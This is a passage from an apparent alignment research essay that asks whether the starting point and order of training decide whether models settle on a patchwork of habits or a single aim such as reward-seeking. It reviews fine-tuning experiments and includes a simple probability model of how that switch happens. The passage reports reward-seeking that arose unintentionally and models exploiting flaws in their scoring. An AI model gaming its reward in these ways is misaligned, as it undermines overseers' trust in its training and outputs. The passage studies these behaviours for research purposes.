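### Evidence about starting points and order

Experiments can partly settle whether simplicity arguments can ignore the path training takes. The clearest evidence that the starting point matters comes from Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models on different data and found that they still behaved differently after the same post-training. But the different data could have changed how easily the models represented each solution, as well as where post-training began.

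Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer harmfully after fine-tuning on bad examples. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmlessness scores. The fine-tuning data also mattered, since different datasets produced different patterns of harm from the same starting model.

Other results suggest that the path training takes may matter less than the solution it reaches. In Soligo and Turner's experiment, learning the narrow solution first did not prevent the model from learning the broad one once they removed the penalty, at least while further training could still lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules, but none produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same or lower loss. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to imitate the outputs of one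 that had learned by reinforcement learning, and it retained old abilities about as well as the original despite the different training method.

These experiments fine-tuned models on narrow tasks. None trained assistants on the same human ratings in several orders and then tested them on prompts like the coffee plan, which would directly test path dependence for the three targets.

Longer reinforcement learning could shift the balance either way. It gives rare patterns more chances to appear and, if the tasks are varied, rewards patterns that work across them. *Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about reward has already emerged without anyone intending it, and Redwood Research sees signs of similar motives in some current models. But a collection of narrow habits, among other causes, can also lead models to exploit flaws in their scoring, so this behaviour doesn't show that a single aim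 has replaced the patchwork. Longer training could also make assistants less like characters, as Marks and colleagues accept.

### Why the starting point might stop mattering

Defenders of simplicity reasoning can accept all these departures but argue that they are temporary. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one reader argues that if reward-seeking generalises very well and local skills don't, training should converge on reward-seeking however rare it was at first. Maintaining separate skills takes resources, and one general pattern could reach the same performance with fewer. The reader adds that this may not hold if reward-seeking merely relies on the local skills to do the work, because adding it would then save no resources and training would not favour it.

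The defence needs training to last long enough that the starting point has little effect on the result. In a simple example, a model with a patchwork of habits has a 1% chance of switching to a single aim in each round of training, and a model with the single aim has a 0.01% chance of switching back. In the long run, the single aim is a hundred times as probable as the patchwork, wherever training starts. But a model that began with the patchwork still has about a 90% chance of having it after 10 rounds, and a less than 2% chance after 500.

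Long training therefore helps only if routes between the solutions exist and the model keeps moving along them. Many routes plausibly exist because the network has so many weights, and random variation between batches can keep it moving after its reward has stopped rising. If that movement explored equally good weights evenly, it would favour solutions that occupy more of parameter space. But when every reply earns full reward, the main systematic push may come from the KL penalty, which pulls replies back towards the starting model's. And if every route from the patchwork to the single aim passed through badly rated replies, the chance of switching could be so small that even 500 million rounds would make no difference.
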